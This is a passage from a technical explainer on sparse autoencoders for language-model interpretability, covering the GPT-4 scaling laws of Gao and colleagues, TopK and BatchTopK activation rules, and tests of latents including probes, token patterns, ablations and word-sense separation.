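Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of different widths until the error stopped improving, and fitted a single formula to the results for GPT-4:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

$L$ is the normalised error, or one minus the explained variance. The fitted values are $\alpha = -0.50$, $\beta_k = 0.26$, $\beta_n = -0.017$ and $\gamma = -0.042$ in the first term, and $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$ in the second. The first term falls as the autoencoder gets wider, but the second doesn't depend on $n$, so widening can't reduce the error below it.

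For $k = 32$ and $n = 131{,}072$, the exponent of the first term is

$$-0.50 + 0.901 - 0.200 - 1.715 = -1.514$$

and $e^{-1.514} \approx 0.22$. The exponent of the second is $-1.32 - 0.295 = -1.615$, which gives 0.20. The predicted error is therefore about 0.42. The table also shows what happens with a much wider autoencoder and with a larger $k$.

| Latents ($n$) | Active latents ($k$) | Part that falls with width | Floor | Normalised error |
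|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 16.8 million | 32 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 131,072 | 256 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Making the autoencoder 128 times wider roughly halves the first term and leaves the floor unchanged. According to the formula, increasing the number of active latents per token from 32 to 256 at the original width would give the same error. That would take far less compute, but there would be eight times as many active latents to interpret for each token. Because $\gamma$ is negative, widening also cuts the first term by a larger fraction when more latents are active. Doubling the width cuts it by about 11% at $k = 32$ and by about 16% at $k = 256$.

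The 0.30 for 16.8 million latents is a prediction for a fully trained autoencoder. The plotted fit stops short of a million latents, and Gao and colleagues trained the largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, without enough compute to reach convergence. The number of tokens an autoencoder needs grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4 (and $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small), so a GPT-4 autoencoder that is 128 times wider needs about 23 times as many. The compute per token also grows roughly in proportion to the width, so the total compute rises about 3,000-fold. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because if tokens keep growing more slowly than width, there will eventually be almost no training data per latent.

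Within the GPT-4 family, with $k$ fixed at 32, larger models need wider autoencoders to reach the same error, and each increase in width helps less than it does for smaller models. An autoencoder that is easily wide enough for GPT-2 small may therefore be much too narrow for GPT-4.

To see what an error of 0.30 means for the language model, Gao and colleagues put the 16-million-latent autoencoder's reconstructions into GPT-4, which then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The autoencoder's loss recovered, the measure that Bricken and colleagues called an overestimate, is 98.2% against a baseline of GPT-4 with its whole residual stream set to zero.

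### Why there seems to be a floor

The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, because an arbitrarily wide autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly. But the formula fits much worse without the floor. They guess that activations mix more and less structured components, and may include some plain noise. To test the effect of noise, they trained autoencoders on random 768-entry vectors. The error fell only as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ on GPT-2 small. Halving the error takes a dictionary 33 million times wider at the first rate and about 14 times wider at the second.

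An error component that falls this slowly would look constant over any range of widths one could test, so the floor may not be a real limit. Its height is also uncertain, because a separate fit of error against training compute has a floor of 0.09, below what the joint formula gives for any plotted $k$. Some of what the autoencoder misses could be structure that doesn't fit a sparse sum of directions, so we can't conclude that 20% of GPT-4's activations is noise.

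### When k approaches the length of the activation

The scaling law holds only while $k$ is small compared with the number of entries in the activation. If $k$ is close to that number, the autoencoder can learn directions that explain most of the variation and keep them active on nearly every token, much as principal component analysis would. It then reconstructs activations well, but sparsity no longer helps separate features.

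Gao and colleagues looked for such solutions in GPT-2 small by measuring how often the 768 most active latents fire. Dense latents began to appear around $k = 256$ and were common at $k = 512$, where the error barely depended on width any more and the latents seemed noticeably harder to interpret. With only 2,048 latents, dense latents are almost unavoidable at $k = 512$, because the average latent has to fire on a quarter of all tokens.

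Many of the GPT-2 small autoencoders contain a few dense latents, some of which are interpretable. The densest fires on about 40% of tokens, more strongly the later a token comes in the passage. Another fires on about 35%, more strongly the earlier a token comes. A third responds to the first position, and a fourth, active on about 20% of tokens, responds most strongly to repetitive text such as lists of dates. A language model plausibly represents position at every token, so a latent for position should be dense.

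Other dense latents look more like training failures. The first-position and repetition latents each have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction and has no clear meaning by itself. Gao and colleagues suspect the partner cancels the other latent's false activations.

### Lower error without more concepts

The scaling law shows that wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better, which does not necessarily mean that they have found more concepts. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$, which could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would be as sparse as possible and make no errors, but it would only be a lookup table, with no information about what different activations have in common.

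Real autoencoders are far from that limit, but comparisons between widths have a milder version of the same problem. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 430 bits when there are 131,072 latents and about 650 bits when there are 16.8 million. The wider autoencoder can therefore pass on more information about each activation even if its latents are no more meaningful. For this reason, Gao and colleagues don't consider it fair to compare errors across widths. They use separate tests to check whether the latents match expected features, have simple explanations and affect few output tokens.

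Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out a more realistic way for width to go to waste. They treat training as a problem of dividing $n$ latents among features. The features have very unequal frequencies, with the $i$-th most common one occurring in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in the scaling law.)

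First suppose that each feature is either present or absent. One latent is enough for each feature, so the best use of $n$ latents is to cover the $n$ most common features, and the remaining loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. In this case, a wider dictionary finds more concepts, in order of how common they are.

But a feature could also be a curve or a surface. For example, a model might place the days of the week around a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained L1 autoencoders on points from a circle, four latents were enough for a rough fit. With 24, each latent covered a short arc, which they call tiling, and the loss was slightly lower. Training therefore favors the extra latents, though it is hard to see what anyone would learn from them.

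Now suppose that the loss on such a feature falls as $m^{-\beta}$ when $m$ latents tile it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, tiling soon stops paying off, and the number of features found still grows in proportion to $n$. If $\beta$ is smaller, latents pile up on the common features and the number found grows only as

$$n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary 128 times wider finds only about 30 times as many features. The effect was even more lopsided in a simulation where only the most common feature could be tiled and all the others were either present or absent. There, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

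The loss follows a power law whether extra latents go to new features or to finer tilings of old ones, with exponent $\alpha$ in one case and $\beta$ in the other. The smooth curves for GPT-4 therefore can't show which of the two happened.

Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real models, but they have some evidence against the bad one. Their circle and its higher-dimensional versions were hollow, so every point was equally far from the centre. That distance corresponds to a feature's strength, which probably varies in real models. When they let it vary, extra latents stopped helping beyond about two per dimension, one for each direction and one for its opposite, like the dictionary pointing right, left, up and down in the toy example.

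They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders that Google DeepMind (2024) released for its Gemma 2 models. Heavy tiling should produce many nearly parallel decoder columns, but they found few. Some autoencoders had 10 to 100 latents with a nearly identical neighbour. In the one they examined, which has about 262,000 latents, all of those neighbours were dead.

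This makes massive tiling unlikely at that width, but it is weaker evidence about 16 million latents. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test TopK on their curved features. TopK has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but it could still encourage tiling, because representing a point on the circle with one latent instead of two leaves one more of the $k$ active latents for another feature.

### Letting the number of active latents vary

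TopK uses exactly $k$ latents on every token, regardless of how much there is to represent. Gao and colleagues call this probably suboptimal and would have preferred to fix only the average number. Their results suggest that tokens differ in how many latents they need, since later tokens in a passage were harder to reconstruct, possibly because more features are active once there is more context.

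TopK autoencoders also adapt too closely to the $k$ used in training. Keeping slightly more latents after training lowers the error a little, but keeping many more raises it substantially. Adding a second loss term, computed with $4k$ latents and given one-eighth of the weight, fixes this but slightly raises the error at the original $k$.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to the batch, the group of tokens that training processes together, instead of to each token. For a batch of $B$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $B \times k$ largest values. Suppose $k = 2$ and there are two tokens, one with values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other with 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. TopK keeps the 0.2 and drops the 0.6. BatchTopK keeps the 0.6 and drops the 0.2, so the first token gets one latent and the second gets three. *Priors in Time* (2025) formally describes BatchTopK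 as having one sparsity constraint shared across the batch, where TopK has a separate one for every token.

The disadvantage is that a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in its batch. This is acceptable in training but not for analysing a particular sentence. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. The finished autoencoder works like JumpReLU with a single threshold for all latents.

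They tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with averages of 16, 32 and 64 active latents. It generally had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and did less damage to the model's predictions. They also compared it with a version of JumpReLU that penalises L0 itself instead of the L1 sum and came out a month after the preprint by Gao and colleagues. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU on both measures. On Gemma 2 2B, it had a lower reconstruction error but did less damage to the model's predictions only at an average of 16 active latents.

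The autoencoder does vary the number of active latents, from one to more than 80 per token. The low end of that range is uninteresting because it comes from the markers that open each text. Bussmann and colleagues expected the latents to be about as interpretable as those from TopK, but didn't test this.

| Rule | Which latents stay active | Number per token | How to set L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Those above zero | Varies | Indirectly, through $\lambda$ |
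| Gated | Those a separate gate selects | Varies | Indirectly, through $\lambda$ |
| JumpReLU | Those above their own threshold | Varies | Through $\lambda$, or a penalty with a target |
| TopK | The $k$ largest on the token | Always $k$ | Directly |
| BatchTopK | The $B \times k$ largest in the batch | Varies around $k$ | Directly, as an average |

None of these rules has displaced the others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout, with a fixed threshold after training. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, uses TopK. Its autoencoders have about 32,000 to 128,000 latents, with $k$ set to 50 or 100. They use the same extra loss for dead latents, also with a weight of 1/32, and almost all of the autoencoders ended up with a negligible number of dead latents.

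Google has stayed with JumpReLU. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million for Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They initialised the encoder as the decoder's transpose, as Gao and colleagues did. Their penalty grows with the square of the difference between L0 and a target, which removes much of the trial and error that Bussmann and colleagues had criticised in JumpReLU.

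They also penalized latents that fire too often. An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. This prevents the dense solutions that appear at large $k$, but it would also rule out the position and repetition latents in GPT-2 small. If Gemma 3 has similar signals, its autoencoders have to split them among several rarer latents or leave them in the reconstruction error.

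## GPT-2 and GPT-4: were the expected features recovered?

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that individual latents mean anything, so Gao and colleagues tested their autoencoders in four more ways. They searched for latents that match each of 61 properties of text, used short token patterns to predict when latents fire, removed latents one at a time to see which output tokens change, and ran the language model on the reconstructions. They report the token-pattern and removal results only for GPT-2 small, so there is less evidence about GPT-4.

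### Looking for 61 expected properties

A good autoencoder should presumably have a latent for French text, or for whether a review is positive. Gao and colleagues collected 61 tasks for features like these, each a set of examples with yes-or-no labels.

| Kind of task | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word phrases | 21 | "social security", "prime factors", "blood pressure" |
| Question answering and moral judgement | 13 | Physical common sense, science questions, justice |
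| Language of a text | 9 | English, Greek, Swedish |
| Facts about people | 8 | Whether someone is alive, or is a politician |
| News topics | 4 | Sports, business |
| Other | 6 | Amazon reviews, toxic comments, base64, text written by GPT-2 |

For every task, they trained a probe on each latent separately. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal values, and here it has only one input. They kept the lowest loss that any latent reached:

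$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log\left(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\right)\right]$$

The label $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $\sigma$ turns $wz_i+b$ into a probability. An autoencoder's score is the average of these losses over the tasks, so lower is better. (The preprint left out the minus signs. The version published at ICLR 2025 restores them and says explicitly that the score is an average.)

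On a task with equally many yes and no examples, answering "50%" every time gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If a latent is either on or off and never fires on a no example, the best probe has a loss of 0.17 when the latent fires on 90% of the yes examples, 0.48 when it fires on half of them, and 0.66 when it fires on a tenth. A latent that covers only a small part of the property therefore scores poorly.

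As a baseline, Gao and colleagues ran the same probes on single channels (entries) of GPT-4's residual stream. This baseline scored 0.600, not much better than guessing if the tasks are balanced. The GPT-4 autoencoders beat it, and their scores improved throughout training even though the training loss doesn't use the labels. In the run with 16 million latents, latents that match the tasks started to develop after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training.

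On GPT-2 small, wider autoencoders generally scored better. Scores rose with $k$ at first, then fell, and were poor at $k = 512$, where many latents are dense. TopK generally beat ReLU at the same sparsity, and both did far better than single entries of the residual stream.

### What a good probe score leaves open

Keeping only the best latent favours wide autoencoders because they have more latents to choose from. GPT-2 small has 768 residual-stream entries, while an autoencoder with 131,072 latents offers 171 times as many candidates. A larger choice raises the best score even when the directions are random. Among 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.13, ignoring the sign. Among 131,072, it is about 0.16. Some of the advantage over single entries could therefore come from the number of candidates, and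 random dictionaries would be a fairer baseline. But the number of latents doesn't change during training, so this can't explain why the scores improved as training went on.

A less obvious problem is that $z_i$ is the latent's value before TopK sets most latents to zero, so a latent can do well on a task even if it rarely makes the top $k$ on the texts in question. A low loss shows that the property can be read off the activation with one row of the encoder, but not that it appears among the $k$ latents a researcher would look at.

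How specific a latent has to be to pass a test depends on the negative examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the source of the phrase tasks and the facts about people, illustrates this with a test for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, a unit that responds to any person will pass. If they are other people, a unit that responds to anything political, including "The Democratic Party", will pass.

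For the phrases, Gurnee and colleagues compared "social security" with "social" before some other word and "security" after some other word. Many individual neurons distinguished these cases almost perfectly, but in a much larger body of text the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. A third of the 61 tasks are therefore of a kind that thoroughly polysemantic units can pass. The latents may well be cleaner than those neurons, but the probes don't measure this.

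Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron that separated title tokens in scientific papers from other tokens with a score above 0.95 out of 1. Yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations, because non-title tokens are so common that even a rare kind of false positive can outnumber the titles. The rest of its activations were on section headings, so the neuron had a coherent meaning, but a broader one than its label.

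The scores also depend on the choice of tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the test makes strong assumptions about which features are natural, and they call the scores quite noisy. A third of the average comes from two-word phrases. About a fifth comes from question answering and moral judgement, where a bad score is hard to interpret because GPT-2 small may not represent the right answer to a science question at all. The 64-token context makes interpretation harder still, since a product review or a reading passage can easily be longer.

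The result is an average loss across tasks, so it doesn't show how many features were recovered. A middling score could mean that every task has a mediocre latent, or that some tasks have an excellent one and others have none.

### Predicting when a latent fires

A latent that passes a probe could still fire on many other things. Gao and colleagues therefore also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a latent and looking for a simple explanation of when it fires. They scored each explanation on two measures:

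$$\text{recall} = P(\text{predicted to fire} \mid \text{fires}), \qquad \text{precision} = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{predicted to fire})$$

One example is a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on *stop*" covers every case where the unit fires, so its recall is 1. But if only one in ten uses of "stop" comes after "don't" or "can't", its precision is 0.1. An earlier OpenAI method, which has a language model predict activations from a written explanation, gave this overly broad explanation a high score because the score depends mostly on recall. Wider autoencoders make the problem worse because their latents are more specific.

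Measuring the precision of written explanations with GPT-4 making the predictions would have taken an extremely large amount of compute. Gao and colleagues instead improved a method from *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) that needs much less. This method describes a unit by a collection of short token patterns, some with wildcards.

To build a pattern, Gao and colleagues start with a token on which the latent fires and find the shortest stretch of text ending at that token that still produces at least half the original activation. They then replace each token in the stretch with a meaningless padding token. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard. They also put a padding token at the front to test whether the latent depends on position in the text.

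Foote and colleagues built and tested their patterns on the 20 examples that activate a neuron most strongly. Gao and colleagues used a random sample of up to 16 activations to build the patterns and another 16 to measure recall. This is a harder test because a random sample includes weaker activations, which are often messier.

The preprint includes two example latents that the published version leaves out, one explained well by the method and one explained badly. The first fires on pranks and puns, in phrases such as "Wine Puns" and "President Prankster". Its patterns have a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they are almost always right when they predict a firing but miss nearly half of the firings. The second fires on digits in dates, times and document numbers. Its patterns have a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, so most of their predictions are wrong and they miss nearly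 all of the firings.

The digit latent may still be meaningful despite its low scores. It might follow a rule about digits that no short list of patterns can express, and Gao and colleagues say that the method captures only very simple patterns. A latent for sarcasm would presumably score low too, however well it worked. Consistent with this concern, latents in earlier layers of GPT-2 small are easier to explain with token patterns, while those in later layers do better on the probes.

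The comparison between TopK and ReLU is more informative because it uses the same kind of explanation for both. At the same width and similar sparsity, TopK had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU and at least 0.9 times the precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. Suppose that a ReLU latent fires 100 times, 60 times on its concept and 40 times weakly on unrelated text. Patterns that match the concept perfectly would have a recall of only 0.6. If TopK removes the 40 weak firings, recall rises to 1. Precision could fall slightly if TopK also removes a few weak firings on the concept itself.

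Latents were generally easiest to explain in autoencoders with many latents and few active at a time. The exception was an autoencoder with 2,048 latents and $k = 512$, which also scored well because its dense latents are trivial to predict. For a latent that fires on 80% of tokens, the explanation "fires on everything" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.8.

Gao and colleagues also scored written explanations for 400 random latents from each GPT-2 small autoencoder. The scores partly distinguished the dense autoencoders from the others but otherwise showed no clear trend with $n$ or $k$.

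### How much of GPT-2 the patterns explain

Precision and recall treat every firing alike, whether strong or weak. To see how much the explanations are worth to the language model, Gao and colleagues replaced every latent's value with the value that its patterns predict, decoded the result and ran GPT-2 small on it. For each latent, they multiplied the predicted value $s$ by a constant $c$ to bring it as close as possible to the true value $a$. The constant that minimises $\mathbb{E}[(a - cs)^2]$ is

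$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

A latent with bad patterns gets a small $c$, because its predictions have little to do with its true values.

In the best case, GPT-2 small predicted text better than a bigram model, which guesses the next token from the current one alone. This is a weak standard for a model that normally uses all the preceding text. The preprint describes the result as an improvement on bigrams, and the published version adds that the patterns leave most of the autoencoder's reconstruction unexplained.

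### Removing one latent at a time

If a latent corresponds to something the language model uses, removing it should have a recognisable effect. Gao and colleagues guessed that the effect should also be sparse, changing the scores (logits) of relatively few output tokens. They tested this at layer 8 of GPT-2 small by setting one active latent to zero and recording how every logit changed at that token and the next 15.

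They first subtracted the median change at each position, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the predictions. Then they put all the remaining changes into one long vector $v$ and calculated

$$m = \left(\frac{\lVert v \rVert_1}{\lVert v \rVert_2}\right)^2$$

$m$ is the effective number of affected tokens. If exactly 50 entries change by the same amount $c$, the numerator is $50c$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{50}\,c$, so $m = 50$. Dividing $m$ by the number of entries in $v$ gives a fraction between 0 and 1.

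The fraction was 10 to 14% for latents and 60% for single entries of the residual stream. A vector of random, normally distributed numbers would give $2/\pi$, or about 64%. By this measure, removing a single entry of the residual stream affects the logits almost as broadly as adding random noise to all of them, while removing a latent is clearly more targeted.

Still, 10 to 14% is a large number of entries. The vector has one entry for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary at each of 16 positions, about 804,000 in total, so 10 to 14% is 80,000 to 113,000 entries. One position accounts for only 6.25% of the vector, so the typical effect must also spread over more than one position.

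However, many of these changes could be tiny. If one logit changes by 1 and 10,000 others change by 0.01, then $m$ is about 5,100, even though only one token was noticeably affected. The measure also doesn't account for the overall size of the effect, so a latent that barely matters can get the same score as one that changes the prediction completely.

Real features may not have sparse effects. A latent for French should promote thousands of French tokens, and a latent for the start of a sentence should promote almost anything with a capital letter. So a low fraction is encouraging, but a high one wouldn't show that a latent is bad.

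Individual latents are easier to judge. One GPT-2 latent fires on text inside quotation marks, especially nested ones, and promotes tokens that close the quotation. Another fires when an unexpected token interrupts a repeating sequence, and promotes further interruptions. Gao and colleagues also found a latent for profanity and forced it to negative values while GPT-2 small generated text. The model swore much less, though it sometimes still copied swear words from the prompt. This kind of intervention is better evidence than any probe score that the model uses a direction, but it covers only a few latents that the researchers went looking for.

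### Why 98.2% is less than it seems

These tests all examine latents one at a time, so they provide little information about what the autoencoder missed. To measure that, Gao and colleagues ran the language model on the reconstructions. The loss recovered for GPT-4 was 98.2%. This figure understates the damage because the baseline sets the residual stream to zero, which deletes everything the model has computed so far, including the identity of the current token. The model's predictions then become terrible, and almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. In the one-layer transformer, the equivalent baseline removed only the MLP's output.

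The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, a model's loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 when the residual stream is set to zero. Recovering 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18. If the baseline were 3 instead of 12, the same reconstruction would recover only 82%.

A gap of 0.18 is also large for a language model, because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. If ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 8%, then going from 2.18 to 2 takes a tenfold increase. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to express the gap in terms of training compute. By this measure, GPT-4 running on the reconstructions has the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

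This doesn't mean that the autoencoder found 10% of GPT-4's features or preserves 10% of its abilities. A model trained with a tenth of the compute can do most of what the larger one does on ordinary text. But the abilities that appear only with the last tenfold increase in compute may be among those researchers most want to understand, and the average loss doesn't show whether the autoencoder preserves them.

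Reconstruction error isn't a reliable measure of this damage either. On GPT-2 small, the activation vector at the first position of a text is more than ten times as long as the others in most layers. The autoencoder reconstructs it with a very low relative error, yet the predictions at that position suffer more than elsewhere. This is probably because most of the vector's length serves attention at later tokens, so a reconstruction can get that part right and still lose the small remainder that helps predict the next token.

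### The tests disagree about k

More latents generally improved all of these results. The number of active latents is a different matter:

| Test on GPT-2 small | Effect of increasing $k$ |
|---|---|
| Probes on expected properties | Better, then worse |
| Explanations from token patterns | Worse, except when latents are dense |
| Sparsity of effects after removal | Better up to $k = 256$, worse at 512 |
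| Running the model on the reconstructions | Better |
| Running the model on values predicted from patterns | Worse |

The dense latents make the results at $k = 512$ easy to discount, but the disagreement at smaller $k$ is real. When $k$ is small, a latent fires only if it is among the strongest few, and those clear cases are probably the ones a short pattern can describe. A larger $k$ lets the autoencoder divide an activation into more parts, which may give each part a narrower effect on the output but also produces more weak activations to explain.

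There is no obvious way to combine these results into one best value of $k$, because the choice depends on whether one wants to describe each latent simply or account for as much of the model as possible. In a discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues said they didn't yet know how to choose $k$ for maximum interpretability and recommended training several autoencoders.

This also makes it risky to judge an autoencoder by any single score. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark covering hundreds of open-source sparse autoencoders, found that gains on indirect measures of quality do not reliably lead to better performance in practice.

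### Latents without a clear meaning

None of the scores directly measures what share of the latents a person could understand. Most latents for GPT-2 small seemed interpretable to Gao and colleagues, even on random activations. In GPT-4 they found more complex latents, including some for a single concept in several languages and some for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But they write that a large fraction of the random activations, especially in GPT-4, are "not yet adequately monosemantic".

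The published paper shows three hand-picked latents and three random ones, with a few examples of each. One of the hand-picked latents fires on ratification in English, Danish and French. The random latents are less striking, but each still shows a pattern. One responds mainly to academies, such as the American Academy of Poets, although one of its examples is about a museum, the Hall of Flame. Another fires mostly on comments in computer code. The last has no obvious topic, but nine of its ten examples contain the word "by", usually to introduce the means by which something happens, as in "connected by the conduit". Three latents are far too few to estimate how common such cases are.

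Even a plausible label can be slightly wrong. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), labels one GPT-4 latent "things (especially humans) being flawed". Most of its sample passages fit, including one about software that has "warts". But another includes the exclamation "What perfection!" about an image without the slightest blur, so the latent may respond to any discussion of whether something is perfect or flawed. OpenAI acknowledges in the announcement that it has no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid.

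Gao and colleagues think that better methods, more latents and more training tokens might fix the latents that still mix meanings. Their results give some reason for hope, since most scores improved with width and the largest autoencoder hadn't finished training. But OpenAI suggests that a full map of the concepts in a model like GPT-4 may take billions or trillions of latents, roughly 60 to 60,000 times as many as in the largest autoencoder it trained.

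## Words with several meanings: does each sense get its own latent?

None of the 61 tasks that Gao and colleagues chose tests whether an autoencoder separates the meanings of a single word. Word senses make a convenient test because dictionaries already list them. Before sparse autoencoders were applied to language models, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used sparse coding to separate the senses of words such as "tie" and "spring". They worked with word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence, so the vector for "tie" has to cover a piece of clothing, a drawn match and the act of tying.

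### Why one vector can be a sum of senses

Imagine relabelling every "tie" in the training text as either tie1 (clothing) or tie2 (a drawn match) and training a separate vector for each. Under a simplified model of how text is produced, Arora and colleagues proved that the original vector is approximately

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{tie1}} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{tie2}}$$

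where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of times each sense occurs.

In this model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of the vectors of the words around it. If three quarters of the uses of "tie" are about clothing and the rest are about sports, clothing contexts contribute three quarters of that average and sports contexts one quarter. A linear transformation preserves these proportions, so the vector for "tie" is a sum of a clothing vector and a sports vector, weighted three to one.

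They tested this by picking random pairs of words and replacing both words in each pair with one invented word that had two known senses. With 10 pairs, the vectors learned with GloVe, a standard embedding method, had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still 0.77.

Recovering the senses from the sum is harder, because a single vector can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore fitted all the words at once, representing each word with at most five of about 2,000 shared directions, which they called atoms. Because there are far fewer atoms than words, the atom for the clothing sense of "tie" also has to be used for "trousers" and "blouse".

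The five atoms for "tie" relate to clothing, sports leagues, low-scoring matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. Those for "spring" relate to times of year, car suspension, flowers, creeks and weather. The last one or two atoms for a word are often mistakes, presumably including the opera singers for "tie". Allowing more than five atoms per word added some senses but also many atoms that matched no sense. The 2,000 atoms are also coarser than dictionary senses, which are far more numerous. Still, the method did about as well as non-native English speakers at picking out a word's real senses from a list of 20.

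A language model's activation for "tie" depends on the sentence, so it should mainly represent the sense in use. One can check whether different latents fire when the word has different senses.

### Comparing the strongest latent in two sentences

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built a test from Word-in-Context, a data set of sentence pairs that share a word. They kept only pairs whose shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small, which left 1,112. The word has the same meaning in half of these pairs and different meanings in the rest. For each sentence, they ran the autoencoder on the activation for the shared word and noted which latent was strongest.

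For "space", there are four possible outcomes:

| Sentences | Same strongest latent | Different strongest latents |
|---|---|---|
| A space between someone's teeth; an open space in the jungle (same meaning) | True positive | False negative |
| A space between someone's teeth; astronauts in outer space (different meanings) | False positive | True negative |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same strongest latent. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different ones. Because the two groups are equally large, accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. Precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest latent that really have the same meaning, and F1 combines it with recall:

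$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

These scores can be misleading because a useless autoencoder can do well on some of them. If the strongest latent is random, it is almost never the same twice, so specificity is nearly 1, as Minegishi and colleagues point out. Recall is then nearly 0 and accuracy is 50%. If the strongest latent is always the same, accuracy is also 50%, but recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

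Some latents seem to represent senses. The strongest latent for "space" in the sense of outer space promotes output tokens such as "flight" and "gravity", while the one for the gap between teeth promotes "Layout" and "vacated". But a publicly available autoencoder for GPT-2 small had a recall of 0.94 and a specificity of only 0.38, so the same latent was strongest in 62% of the pairs with different meanings. Public autoencoders for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B had accuracies of 51% and 52%, hardly better than chance.

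### Wider dictionaries and no sparsity penalty

For most of their experiments, Minegishi and colleagues trained their own ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, using text from Word-in-Context itself. Accuracy generally improved with width:

| Expansion factor | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
| Accuracy, layer 4 | 60.1% | 63.3% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
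| Accuracy, layer 6 | 49.8% | 62.0% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 66.9% |

They conclude that the gains level off at an expansion factor of about 64. The gains clearly get smaller, but it is hard to say exactly where they stop, because the drop at the end of the layer 4 series is about ten pairs out of 1,112 and accuracy at layer 6 is still rising.

On this test, removing the sparsity penalty lowered accuracy, precision, recall and F1, with recall falling the most. This may be because, when many latents are active at similar strengths, a small change in the sentence can change which one is strongest even if the meaning stays the same.

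### Is ReLU really better than TopK?

The most surprising result is the ranking of activation rules by F1, with ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK last. This is nearly the reverse of their order on reconstruction error. Minegishi and colleagues take it as evidence that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't necessarily produce better latents. (One caption in their appendix puts JumpReLU first, which contradicts the main text.)

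The ranking looks different once accuracy is included. They don't list accuracy for these runs, but recall and F1 are enough to calculate it:

| Autoencoder, layer 4 | Active latents | Recall | F1 | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 531 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 72% |
| JumpReLU (threshold starting at 0.001) | 729 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 50% |
| TopK, $k=384$ | 383 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 67% |
| TopK, $k=192$ | 190 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 53% |
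| TopK, $k=96$ | 96 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 52% |
| Always the same latent | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 50% |

In nearly every pair, this JumpReLU autoencoder has the same strongest latent in both contexts, whether or not the word's meaning is the same. It ranks above TopK only because this raises its F1. TopK with $k=384$ has a lower F1 but separates the senses far better, and it has the highest precision of all the layer 4 runs. At layer 6, TopK with $k=192$ outperforms the listed JumpReLU runs even on F1.

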